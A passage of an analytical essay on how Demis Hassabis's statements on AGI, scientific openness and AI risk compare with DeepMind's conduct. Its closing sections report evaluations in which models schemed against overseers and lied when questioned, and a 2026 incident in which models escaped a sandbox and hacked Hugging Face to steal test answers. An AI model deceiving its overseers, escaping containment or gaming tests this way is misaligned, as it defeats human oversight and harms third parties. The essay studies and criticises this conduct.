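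The January 2026 list has four items, more than "one or two", but he may expect one idea to solve several of them. A system that could safely update itself while people used it would have both continual learning and a better memory, and *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* notes that he sometimes seems to treat the two as the same thing. Planning looks more separate. If scaling solves consistency, two breakthroughs might be a fair estimate.

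As a former memory researcher, Hassabis would naturally notice that AI models forget, but people without that background can see it too. Kantrowitz raised the weakness himself, saying that the models had a "goldfish brain".

### What the position rules out

Hassabis's prediction leaves open whether scaling alone will be enough, but it does exclude some outcomes. If LeCun is right and AGI comes from a design in which large models play no important part, Hassabis will have been wrong about the one thing he said he was sure of. He will also have been wrong if AGI takes six more ideas as big as the transformer, although six was the lower figure he gave in 2018.

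Hassabis's position doesn't help predict whether scaling alone will lead to AGI or new breakthroughs will be needed, which is what people in the industry argue about most. He gave the two outcomes equal odds in 2025 and only slightly unequal odds in 2026, so neither would prove him very wrong. The distinction is also blurry, because he told Kantrowitz that "scaling up" itself involves innovation. If AGI arrived in 2029 from a bigger model with longer thinking time and a clever way of saving notes, supporters of scaling would credit scaling, and Hassabis could call the note-saving method a breakthrough.

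Hassabis could make his claim that scaling alone isn't enough easier to test by saying in advance what would count as evidence. Continual learning is the obvious candidate because it's specific. He will have been right that something was missing if models need a new way to change their own weights without forgetting, but not if they come to learn on the job through longer context and saved notes, which would take only scaling and ordinary engineering.

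The position suits Google. Few other companies can claim to be strong in both computing power and research, and Hassabis makes this point in almost every interview where scaling comes up. He told Fridman that he rather liked it when "the terrain gets harder", because true research was where his lab had an edge. He told Kantrowitz that Google could pursue both routes "with maximum force", and Stebbings that labs able to invent new algorithms would gain a bigger advantage over the next few years. In July 2025 he estimated that 80–90% of modern AI's breakthroughs came from Google's labs, and by the following spring he put the figure at about 90%. These estimates are more promotional than rigorous, since he chose what counts as a breakthrough.

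When Kantrowitz asked whether disappointing training runs could make the industry's spending on data centres worthless, Hassabis called it plausible but unlikely, and said his job was to make sure that "we win either way". Dividing resources between two uncertain routes is a sensible business strategy, but a manager would do it whether he thought scaling alone had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being enough. The half-and-half split is therefore weak evidence of what Hassabis believes.

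Commercial interest is a weaker explanation for the direction his view moved. In 2018 DeepMind was a research lab that needed a patient owner, and a long list of missing breakthroughs was a good reason to keep paying for research. After 2022 Google needed to sell LLMs, and he started to call them necessary. Both positions were convenient, but he also made two admissions that didn't help to sell anything. He volunteered that his old research plan had overestimated what needed inventing, which amounts to conceding that rivals who concentrated on scale had seen something he hadn't. He also told Stebbings that returns from scaling were falling a little, at a time when Alphabet was planning to spend more on data centres than ever.

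### The results of 2025 and 2026

Hassabis's own record gives advocates of pure scaling a strong argument. He expected that AI would need a breakthrough to learn concepts, but larger models learned them without one. He told Fridman that he would once have said a system must act in the world, through a robot or at least a simulation, to learn intuitive physics. Then Google's video generator Veo learned to render liquids, materials and light convincingly from recorded video. If he was wrong twice about what scaling couldn't do, he may also be wrong about memory and planning. His 50/50 estimate in 2025 was reasonable given that experience.

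Veo doesn't settle the question, though. Its clips lasted about eight seconds, and Hassabis told Kantrowitz they weren't completely accurate. He compared what it had learned to a child's sense of physics, well short of a physicist's. A robot planning an afternoon's work would need predictions that stayed reliable for hours.

The thinking systems are evidence for both sides. They support Hassabis's February 2024 bet that reinforcement learning would return and that models needed something added to work through chains of reasoning. They also support the scaling camp, because they began with an ordinary large model and improved when given more computing time.

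AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system from 2025 that writes and improves algorithms, is better evidence for his preferred combination. An LLM proposes changes to a program, and an evolutionary search tests them and builds on the best. It found a faster way to multiply matrices, the large grids of numbers used in most of a neural network's computation. Hassabis called such hybrids very promising, but said that AlphaEvolve made small improvements to well-defined problems and could not have come up with the transformer. He doubted that a "naive search on top of a model" would be enough for real scientific creativity. That goes beyond what he told Patel in 2024, when he presented planning and search as the main missing piece.

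AI's success in mathematics has not changed Hassabis's mind about invention. By January 2026 AI systems were solving some of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved, but Hassabis told Kantrowitz that it didn't matter how many they solved, because he was waiting for a system that could come up with a breakthrough conjecture. This position became harder to defend, at least as an argument that existing methods are running out, after the run of AI-assisted results that led Legg to raise his odds of AGI later that year. Systems that can prove theorems at a high level may need less help choosing which ones to prove than Hassabis assumed, even though the two tasks are different.

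Sceptics of LLMs can point out that the remaining problems are old. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* notes that researchers were publishing on hierarchical reinforcement learning, a way of breaking long tasks into shorter ones, in the early 1990s. The post's author doubts that problems this old will all be solved within a few years, especially when most of the money goes into scaling. He or she also suggests asking forecasters about each missing capability separately, and predicts that most would then give later dates for AGI. That prediction seems right for forecasters who assume the problems will be solved one after another. It's less convincing if a single idea could solve several, or if researchers work on them all at once with far more computing power than anyone had in the 1990s.

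The industry may also have become worse at producing the kind of idea that Hassabis says it needs. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, from January 2026, reports that researchers at the leading labs tend to dismiss the effect of secrecy on progress, because people change jobs so often that ideas travel with them. Hassabis disagreed, though he didn't say how large the effect was. He recalled when only a few dozen people worked seriously on AI and most were good friends. According to the article, the commercial race has made breakthroughs less likely. The race also brings in the money for computing power. Secrecy does little harm if scaling is enough, but it matters more if one or two big ideas are still missing, because the labs are now looking for them separately.

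## Did the lab's conduct match his talk of scientific method?

Hassabis ran one of the labs that had started to share less of their research. In his January 2026 interview with Semafor, he said commercial pressure meant some research "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called "a shame" but "understandable". That is awkward for someone who says the scientific method is the right way to deal with AI's risks.

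Hassabis uses the language of science about three things. Sometimes he means how his lab does research, by running experiments and publishing the results. Sometimes he means the purpose of AI, which he sees as making discoveries. Since ChatGPT, he has often meant studying a dangerous technology before anyone releases it. A lab could easily live up to one of these and not the others.

| Date | His words | Where | Subject |
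|---|---|---|---|
| 2010s onwards | "To solve intelligence and then to use that to solve everything else" | DeepMind's mission, as Whipple gives it | Purpose of AI |
| 2016 | Comparison of DeepMind with the Apollo programme | Press | Running research |
| Jan 2023 | Some rivals are like "experimentalists" unaware that their material is dangerous | TIME | Risk |
| Feb 2024 | "open source and open science" | Patel | Running research |
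| Feb 2024 | Against "live A/B testing" and "move fast and break things" | Patel | Risk |
| July 2025 | "relentless shipping" | Fridman | Products |
| July 2025 | "really the only ones using it for science" | Fridman | Purpose of AI |
| July 2025 | "use the scientific method to do more research" | Fridman | Risk |

The Apollo comparison fits badly with the later phrases. The Moon landings were a government crash programme with a deadline and a rival, but in 2025 Hassabis told Fridman he hoped the last steps to AGI would look more like CERN.

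### Publishing

In the 2010s, DeepMind's conduct largely matched Hassabis's talk of scientific method. It published AlphaGo's method in Nature in January 2016, about six weeks before the match with Lee, so any rival could read how the program worked. It published AlphaZero in Science in December 2018. Volunteers used the published method to build Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learns chess in the same way, which was a strong replication of DeepMind's work.

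AlphaFold faced an even stricter test in CASP, a contest held every two years. The organisers give research teams the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes other laboratories have measured but not yet made public. The teams submit predictions, and judges compare them with the measurements. Competitors can't tune their programs to the answers because they don't have them. AlphaFold 2's reputation rests on its results in the 2020 contest.

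Hassabis has still exaggerated how open the lab was. He told Patel that DeepMind had published thousands of papers, and described AlphaFold, the transformer and AlphaGo as "published and open source". DeepMind never released AlphaGo's code, so the volunteers had to write their own.

Publishing also carried little commercial risk in those years. DeepMind sold its services mostly inside Alphabet, so a competitor who read its papers could not take its customers. "The early premise was that you'd only be researching", a member of staff told Sifted, which also reported that in 2022 DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers, behind only Meta and Google. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about Hassabis, credits Google's cash with letting the scientists do open-ended research without worrying as much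 about revenue. The lab's commitment to publishing therefore went largely untested until it had commercial interests to protect.

From 2023, DeepMind had something to lose by publishing its research. Google had published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it. Anyone running Google's AI research after that would have asked whether to publish the next such idea.

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers now needed several approvals before they could publish, and certain papers had to wait six months, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), which summarises the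 report. Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) adds that the wait applied to strategically sensitive work on generative AI, and that it became harder to publish papers that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed commercially valuable techniques.

Hassabis told Fridman that a new version of Gemini takes "roughly six months or something" to train and turn into a product. A six-month embargo therefore lets Google use an idea in one full generation of its models before a rival can read about it. Most of the idea's commercial value may be gone by then, though a university researcher who wants to build on it has lost only half a year.

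The other reported practice was worse. Researchers said that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing poorly, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If a lab's model wins ten tests against a rival's and loses ten, and managers hold back the losses, readers see a model that won every time, even though every paper they read is accurate. Medical researchers have fought this problem, called publication bias, for decades.

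Sherwood News also says that DeepMind held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The lab seems to have held back whatever might cause commercial trouble, whether it made Google or a rival look bad.

Less than four months after that report, Hassabis told Fridman that there is "no such thing as failure" in open-ended research. He said a well-designed experiment splits the possible explanations in two, so researchers can learn as much from a negative result as from a positive one. He is right, and this is the best argument against what his lab was reportedly doing, because only people at Google can learn from a negative result that stays inside the company.

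The evidence for the rules is fairly good. DeepMind conceded that its policies had changed when it replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating them to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to wider research. Hassabis's remark to Semafor nine months later confirms the motive. The evidence that managers blocked unfavourable results is weaker, because it depends on the researchers' word, and a researcher whose paper was rejected for poor quality may well believe the reason was commercial.

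Hodson had already found layers of internal review at DeepMind in 2019, when the lab worried about frightening the public. By 2025, the lab was using that review to avoid helping competitors.

The lab still shares some of its research. It published its ten-faculty framework for measuring AGI in 2026, and The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* notes that Google builds its Gemma models, which anyone can download, from the same research as Gemini 3. Outside scientists can examine how these models work, but the models don't replace papers, because a finished model doesn't show which of a lab's ideas worked and which failed.

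Tom Hurd, whose company Zeki Data tracks where AI researchers work, told Nolan that DeepMind's trouble keeping staff coincided with the tighter rules. In the second quarter of 2023, about 12 researchers and engineers joined for every one who left; by the third quarter of 2026, about two did. The rules may have contributed, but current and former staff gave Nolan many other reasons, including rivals' pay, low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race.

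Whatever the cause, the departures weakened Hassabis's frequent claim that Google has the deepest bench of researchers. In his July 2025 conversation with Fridman, he named five people as examples of the lab's talent or as leaders of its work on Gemini: Kavukcuoglu, Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Noam Shazeer and David Silver. By August 2026, only Kavukcuoglu was still there.

### AI for discovery

The record supports Hassabis on the purpose of AI. Patel asked him in 2024 why DeepMind bothered with specialised scientific systems if AGI was ten or twenty years off and could do the work itself. Hassabis answered that the founders had always said AI could bring people large benefits before AGI arrived. AlphaFold is evidence for this, since more than two million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold 2, by Sherwood News' count. DeepMind published its method with working code in July 2021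 and began releasing predicted structures the same month.

A company that mainly wanted to sell protein predictions would have kept those structures and charged for access. Drug companies would presumably have paid.

Alphabet did set up a company to profit from the technology. It announced Isomorphic Labs in November 2021, and Hassabis is still its chief executive, according to 24tv.ua's *Google меняет руководство DeepMind на фоне новой волны борьбы за искусственный интеллект*. Using AI to find medicines is the sort of thing he had been promising since the 2010s, but Isomorphic gave Alphabet a reason to share AlphaFold's successors less freely.

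In May 2024, DeepMind and Isomorphic described AlphaFold 3 in Nature without releasing the code. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs, so it matters much more to a drug company than AlphaFold 2. Scientists could use it through a website that limited daily predictions and ruled out commercial work. Researchers protested in an open letter that they could neither check nor build on the result. In November, DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the trained model.

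When Hassabis told Fridman in 2025 that he was in favour of open science and open source, and that "we did it with all our science projects like AlphaFold", his description fit AlphaFold 2. For AlphaFold 3 he had found a compromise, similar to those that many university spin-outs make but don't usually describe as open source. Academics eventually got most of what they wanted, and Isomorphic kept the drug business.

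The changes to the AlphaFold team look less bad on closer inspection. Engadget reported in 2026 that Google had disbanded the team. Nolan reports that 13 of the 29 named authors of the AlphaFold 2 paper have left DeepMind and, citing the Financial Times, that the company reassigned most of the original authors in the year to July 2026. Some went to Gemini projects, but others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic, which all use AI for science. Zeki's figures also show the lab gaining ground in machine learning for science while losing ground in language models, the opposite of what we would expect if Google had simply given up science for chatbots.

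The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy*, which carries a Reuters report, says that under Hassabis the lab pursued a wider range of research than its rivals, and that he worked against some efforts that could have brought Alphabet new revenue. His allies at Google deny that he neglected the business. Four of Reuters' sources said that some DeepMind leaders lost influence from 2025, as Kavukcuoglu became the central figure behind Gemini. If Reuters is right, this is good evidence that Hassabis's talk about science is sincere, since his choices lost him influence.

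Hassabis went further in July 2025. Fridman said he would love to see other labs do more science, and Hassabis replied that the others all talk about it, "but I think we're really the only ones using it for science".

As a statement about AI companies in general, that was wrong when he said it. Microsoft had published two systems in Nature that year: MatterGen, which proposes new materials with requested properties, and Aurora, which forecasts weather and air pollution. In 2022, Meta had released more than 600 million predicted protein structures, about three times as many as AlphaFold's database contained, though Meta's predictions were generally less accurate.

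Hassabis probably meant the few labs competing to build the most capable general models, and his claim is stronger when limited to them. In mid-2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a scientific result close to AlphaFold in importance. Meta cut the team behind its protein structures within months of releasing them, which also supports his claim.

The narrower claim did not hold for long. In August 2025 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences reported that a purpose-built model had redesigned two of the proteins used to turn adult cells back into stem cells. Later that year both OpenAI and Anthropic set up programmes for scientists. In June 2026 Hassabis's fellow Nobel laureate, John Jumper, left for Anthropic, and two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. By then Hassabis had already moved to a more cautious claim, telling Semafor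 in January 2026 only that the AI industry "needs to be doing more" of this work.

Part of the disagreement is about which kind of project counts. DeepMind typically designs a system around one scientific problem with a measurable goal, such as predicting a protein's shape. Its rivals more often offer scientists a general model and let them choose the problem. The approach behind AlphaFold has the better record so far, but the rivals' approach is closer to what Hassabis expects AGI to do.

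### Testing on the public

An A/B test is an ordinary scientific experiment in which a company shows two versions of a product to different groups of users and keeps whichever does better. Websites use it to choose the colour of a button. In 2024, Hassabis objected to running such experiments "out in the world" with very consequential systems, whose unintended effects could be severe. By the time the experimenter learns the result, the harm has happened to people who did not agree to take part. He had made much the same point in TIME a year earlier, when he compared the public to guinea pigs.

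Google, meanwhile, had several launches go wrong in public.

In February 2023 Google's advertisement for its chatbot Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken that picture years earlier, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Hassabis can't fairly be blamed, because he did not run the merged lab, Google DeepMind, until April.

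Hassabis was, however, responsible for the first Gemini model. Google promoted it in December 2023 with a video in which it seemed to chat aloud, in real time, about drawings and objects. Google's staff had given it still images and typed prompts, then cut the delays. Google disclosed some of this in the small print. The model did produce the answers, but no journal would have accepted a figure made that way, and the demonstration was far less rigorous than AlphaFold's blind test three years earlier.

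In February 2024, the month Patel's episode came out, Gemini's image generator produced pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform when asked for German soldiers of 1943. Google turned off images of people. It explained that it had tuned the program to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where a range makes no sense. Hassabis said he hoped the feature would be back within weeks, but it took about six months. That May, Google's search page began to display answers written by a version of Gemini, one of which suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on.

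These failures embarrassed Google, but none of them did serious harm. Hassabis had also told Patel that current systems were "not dangerous", though they might become so in a few years. By his own standard, the warning about live testing did not yet apply to Gemini. His position was therefore consistent, but it also meant that the warning put no limits on anyone when he gave it, and that each lab decides for itself when a system is consequential enough to need more care.

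Hassabis gave a scientific argument for releasing products, that they stop a lab's measures of progress from drifting. He told Patel that real use "keeps you honest". Physicists want theories to make predictions that others can check for the same reason. Describing Gemini in 2025, he told Fridman that labs need benchmarks but must not tune their models too closely to them, and that Google also watches "the direct stats" from people using its products.

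Releasing a model to millions of users is a very good way to find out whether it is useful, confusing or too wordy, but a terrible way to find out whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, because even one success would be too many. Hassabis seems to accept this. He told Patel that if testers found that a model could help a layperson make such a weapon, the lab would need to fix it before general release. The argument about honesty therefore justifies quick releases only for finding faults that can safely be discovered late.

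His praise of speed in July 2025 didn't make that distinction. He told Fridman that the rate of progress was the most important thing, and that what the lab called "relentless progress" and "relentless shipping of that progress" had been very successful. He was "continually fighting and cutting away bureaucracy" so that the cultures of research and shipping could both flourish. He added that Google had struck a good balance "whilst being responsible with it". But that spring his researchers had reported that papers needed more approvals. At least in those months, the lab seems to have added bureaucracy that slowed science while cutting bureaucracy that slowed products.

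"Relentless shipping" does not mean the same as "move fast and break things", because someone with enough testers can ship quickly and still test thoroughly. Still, in 2024 Hassabis had told Patel that he hoped care would not get lost in "this huge rush". Seventeen months later, just after Fridman told him that Google was now winning, he spoke with evident pride of "relentless shipping", a phrase that describes a rush very well.

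Google's later delays don't help his case much either. According to The Business Times, Google held back its flagship Gemini model in the summer of 2026 because tests showed it lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding. A company that didn't care about safety would have done the same.

The release of Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026, comes closer to what Hassabis had asked for. Kavukcuoglu wrote that introducing capabilities of this level safely called for a gradual approach. Google gave the American government access first and planned to collect feedback from testers before releasing the model to the public, according to the Slovenian report *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*. Hassabis no longer ran the lab by then, and Anthropic had already limited its Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations. The announcement also came a day after Google's chief executive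 signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The approach matches Hassabis's words from 2024, but the industry's practice had changed by 2026, and he may have had little to do with this decision.

In the weeks after Hassabis stepped down, Google decided to move the 90 people who assess its models' risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, out of DeepMind and into Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some of the team feared for their independence and access to developers, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), which cites Quartz. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, said that it would keep its access, computing power and staff numbers, and that publishing its findings outside Google would stay important.

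Separating testers from the people whose work they test has some merit, for the same reason that scientists don't referee their own papers. But the team's new neighbours also have an interest in the results, because their job is to persuade governments that Google's models are safe.

Scientists also need to be able to criticise each other's work, and some at DeepMind could not safely do so. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned over Google's military work, published a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He said that it "forbids any criticism forever". IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a Google executive then told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave, and that Google dropped the lifetime part for new employees but left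 existing contracts unchanged. British law voids such clauses where they would stop a whistleblower's protected disclosure, but a researcher who thinks a safety test was badly designed may not qualify. Google says that staff can raise concerns internally. Hassabis was in charge when Kirsch signed, though a chief executive is unlikely to have read a standard employment contract.

Hassabis returned to his argument about method in a July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The blogger thezvi, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, quotes him as confident that people can deal with AI's technical risks "but only if we give ourselves the time and space". A year earlier he had told Fridman that the world probably needed ten times as much research on those risks. In the essay, he proposed that an American standards body test the most advanced models and have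 developers address their weaknesses, before and after release.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, replied that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once tests showed that a model was dangerous. This is a little unfair, since fixing the fault is a plan. But the scientific method can only show whether the fault exists and whether the fix worked. If the fix fails, someone still has to decide to stop, and that person may be running a company that has promised its next model in six months.

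## How do the risk statements he signed compare with what he says aloud?

Hassabis has signed several public statements about the dangers of AI since 2015. He has not signed others, including one whose signatories wanted labs like his to stop training bigger models. These texts are a useful check on his claim to consistency because their wording is fixed and no journalist shortened them. But he could only accept or refuse words that other people had chosen, whereas he can qualify his answers in an interview.

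| Date | Text | What the signatories asked for or promised | His name | What he said at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2015 | Letter on research priorities | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | Yes | Jan 2016: Google's ethics board was "progressing very well" |
| July 2015 | Letter on autonomous weapons | A ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control" | Yes | As above |
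| 2017 | Asilomar principles | 23 principles, one on existential risks | Press coverage named him as an endorser | No interview from 2017 in the record |
| July 2018 | Pledge on lethal autonomous weapons | Never to help develop, make, trade or use them | Yes, first among individuals | Dec 2018: "cautiously concerned but not hyperbolic", in Whipple's words |
| Mar 2023 | Pause letter | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | No, by his own account | Jan 2023: compared the public to guinea pigs |
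| May 2023 | Sentence on extinction | Treat the risk as a global priority | Yes, third | May 2023: AGI perhaps "just a few years" away |
| Oct 2025 | Statement on superintelligence | Prohibit its development until it is safe and the public agrees | Not among the names the organisers announced | July 2025: p(doom) is "definitely non-zero" |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | American support for the tools needed to slow AI development | Not among the signatories named in the press | July 2026: called for "urgent action" |

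### The letters before ChatGPT

The first of the eight texts was *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The Institute organised six of the eight. The text's page is now dated October, but *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, is dated 11 January and includes all three DeepMind founders among the first 70 or so signatories.

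AI Magazine printed the letter that December as Russell, Dietterich and colleagues' *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with Hassabis sixth of the ten names in the byline. His place there doesn't show that he wrote any of it, because the ten names are the first ten signatories on the Institute's page, in the same order.

Hassabis's signature on the letter doesn't show how worried he was, because the letter committed its signatories to little. They wanted more research because AI systems "must do what we want them to do", mentioned unspecified "pitfalls" and hoped that AI might help to end disease and poverty. Yann LeCun, who thinks fears of AI taking over are badly overblown, signed it, and so did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone.

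That July he signed a narrower letter. Portside's copy, *Autonomous Weapons*, lists him as "Google DeepMind, CEO". The signatories thought weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves were feasible within years, and feared that cheap versions would reach terrorists and dictators. They wanted a ban on offensive weapons of this kind.

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of a conference in California where Hassabis spoke on a panel about superintelligence. They are much closer to the arguments of the 2020s. Endorsers agreed that "catastrophic or existential risks" needed planning and effort in proportion to their expected impact, that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that systems that could recursively improve themselves needed strict controls. They also agreed that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather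 than one state or organization".

If the press reported his endorsement correctly, Hassabis had accepted the idea of existential risk from AI almost six years before ChatGPT. That endorsement is better evidence for his consistency than anything in his interviews of the 2010s. He sounded much calmer in the 2018 Times profile. The contrast may come from Whipple's choice of quotations, but Hassabis also knew that a national newspaper would reach far more people than a list of principles on a charity's website.

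### A pause and a sentence

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to force them if they refused. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The partial list of signatories in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* includes the DeepMind researchers Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar. Hassabis later said he had refused to sign because a six-month moratorium would not help.

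Ten weeks later he did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence that puts "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hassabis's name is third, after Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Legg, David Silver and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, also signed. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether this was a marketing ploy, since a company that calls its technology dangerous is also calling it powerful.

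The earlier texts weaken the suspicion that his warnings are marketing. DeepMind sold almost nothing to the public in 2015 and 2017, and according to Hodson it was then trying not to frighten people about AGI, so a warning that suited Google's marketing in 2023 would have been a nuisance to DeepMind in 2017. The suspicion is still reasonable for anyone who first heard Hassabis on the subject in 2023, when his lab had just become responsible for Google's answer to ChatGPT.

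The sentence is also weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't specify how likely extinction is. If a signatory put the chance at one in 500, the expected death toll among eight billion people would be 16 million, roughly the World Health Organization's estimate of excess deaths in the first two years of Covid-19. She could sincerely rank the risk beside pandemics while being 99.8% sure that extinction would never happen. Someone who thought extinction more likely than not could also sign it.

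Hassabis later said he hesitated before signing the statement. He would have liked a second sentence on how much good AI could do, but he signed because he wanted credible people to contradict the claim that there was no risk at all. His reason was tactical, based on how his name would affect a public argument, but it seems unlikely that he would have signed if he thought the danger was imaginary.

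That October, shortly before Britain's AI safety summit, Hassabis used a different comparison in his own words, telling the Guardian that the world must take AI's risks as seriously as climate change. This was a little milder than the statement he had signed. Both treat AI's risks as similarly important, but climate change is a slow problem that governments manage over decades, and few people expect it to cause human extinction.

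### What he says in interviews

Hassabis usually divides the dangers into two classes. The first is misuse, in which a person or a hostile state uses a general system to do harm. The second is loss of control, in which the system does something its makers did not want and can't easily stop. He told Fridman in July 2025 that he worried about both.

His clearest statement on misuse is about open models, which anyone can download and alter. He asked Patel in February 2024 how supporters of open source would stop "bad actors, individuals or up to rogue states" from repurposing general systems, and said he had not heard a convincing answer. Google began releasing its own open models, Gemma, that same month. He can defend this because the Gemma models were much smaller than Gemini and he had asked only for "some balance", but he has not said at what level of ability Google would stop releasing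 them. He also worried about theft, and told Patel that Google's defences were already the best in the corporate world but that within three to five years he would want air gaps (computers with no connection to outside networks).

Loss of control is harder to illustrate because it has not yet happened on a large scale. Hassabis said in 2024 that researchers lacked good tests for whether a system could deceive them or copy its own code to another computer. He wanted to study advanced systems inside hardened sandboxes, sealed computing environments built "both to keep the AI in and to keep hackers out", and to use narrow AI tools to help people understand what more general systems were doing.

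Hassabis called deception a "root node" trait, meaning that other dangers depend on it. If researchers are confident that a system reports its reasoning honestly, they can ask it to explain itself. He said he could never have found the best moves of Garry Kasparov or Magnus Carlsen, but they could explain a move afterwards and he would understand it. But a grandmaster has no reason to mislead him. A deceptive system could give an equally clear explanation, and the better it was at deception, the more likely it would be to pass a test of honesty. Hassabis's plan therefore depends on tests for deception that he said did not exist.

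In 2025, Fridman asked Hassabis for his p(doom), his probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. Hassabis refused to give a number, saying it would imply a precision nobody has. He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and probably not negligible, and said cautious optimism was the sensible attitude given so much uncertainty and such high stakes.

In the same conversation he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, although that also depends on inventions nobody has made and on how fast other people work. He could fairly reply that researchers can measure how quickly systems improve, whereas nobody has a track record of civilisations that built AGI. But whatever his scientific reasons, he also had a commercial reason to give a date for AGI and withhold a probability of extinction. A forecast of AGI brings an AI company investors and recruits, while a 10% chance of extinction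 from its chief executive would keep coming up in hearings and news stories.

Hassabis's answer that the risk is "non-negligible" fits any estimate from well under 1% to 50% or more. An engineer would not call a one-in-200 chance of a bridge collapsing negligible. The answer does rule out LeCun's position and the claim that talk of extinction is only marketing. The sentence Hassabis signed in 2023 rules out the same views and few others, so on the central question, what he says aloud closely matches what he signed.

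### Self-improving systems

In interviews, Hassabis has become more cautious about AI self-improvement. When Patel asked in 2024 whether an AGI would speed up AI research, Hassabis said that this was "potentially possible", and that he could imagine systems being good at designing their successors, though "we also have to think about the safety implications". In July 2025 he told Fridman that a hard takeoff might not be desirable even if someone could bring it about. In a hard takeoff, AI systems design better versions of themselves so quickly that people can't keep up. In November 2026 Sina reported on his conversation with Hoffman under a headline that included his view that recursive self-improvement is frightening.

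All of this is compatible with the 2017 principle on strict controls, but that principle became harder to act on because by then Kavukcuoglu was attributing Google's recent progress to models that helped develop newer ones. Using a model to write training code is not the runaway loop Hassabis was worried about. Still, it may be hard to say when a model's help becomes a process people no longer control, and Hassabis has not proposed a limit.

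### What would make him stop

Hassabis was most specific about safety when Patel asked what he might see the next morning that would make him stop training Gemini 2. He described a system that did something its makers had explicitly forbidden and then "lied about it". In that case, he said, the lab would "ideally pause" and find out why before continuing.

The example combines disobedience with concealment. A model that ignores an instruction may have misunderstood it, but one that then lies about it has some representation of what its makers wanted and of how to avoid their reaction. That makes it a sensible place to draw a line. However, "ideally" leaves room for a lab that would lose too much by pausing, and he did not say who would decide or how long the investigation would last.

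Testers have since produced something close to the condition Hassabis described to Patel. In December 2024 the London group Apollo Research gave several leading models a goal and put them in situations where deceit would help them reach it. Most of the models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, sometimes schemed against the people overseeing them, and one OpenAI model usually kept denying it when questioned. Google announced Gemini 2.0 within a week. The announcement was consistent with what Hassabis had told Patel, because the testers had staged the situations and pushed the models hard towards their goals. But the episode suggests that people will rarely all agree that his condition has been met, since researchers can nearly always argue that the test provoked the behaviour.

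A more serious case occurred at a competitor in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet through an unknown vulnerability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI deactivated the model that was unreleased and restricted access to it. Two years earlier, Hassabis had proposed sandboxes as the place where a lab could safely encounter its first nasty surprise, but this one failed to contain the models.

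At a summit in Dublin that October, Hassabis called such incidents "early warning shots", according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind's Hassabis calls AI hacks 'early warning shots'*. He thought the systems were not yet powerful enough to do major harm but might be over the "next year and the next couple years" without more work on security. He wanted labs to borrow methods from biology and the nuclear industry, and an international body to certify systems in proportion to their risk. Cybernews' *Google's AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* adds that he still wanted secure sandboxes and would give defenders the most capable systems before general release so they could find and fix weaknesses first.

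These remarks closely match his February 2024 warning to Patel that systems might become dangerous in a few years, or by about 2027. In October 2026 he thought major incidents were possible in 2027 or 2028, so his date for dangerous systems has moved very little, much like his date for AGI. His tone has changed, which is understandable now that the danger he warned of is a year away and other labs' systems have provided examples.

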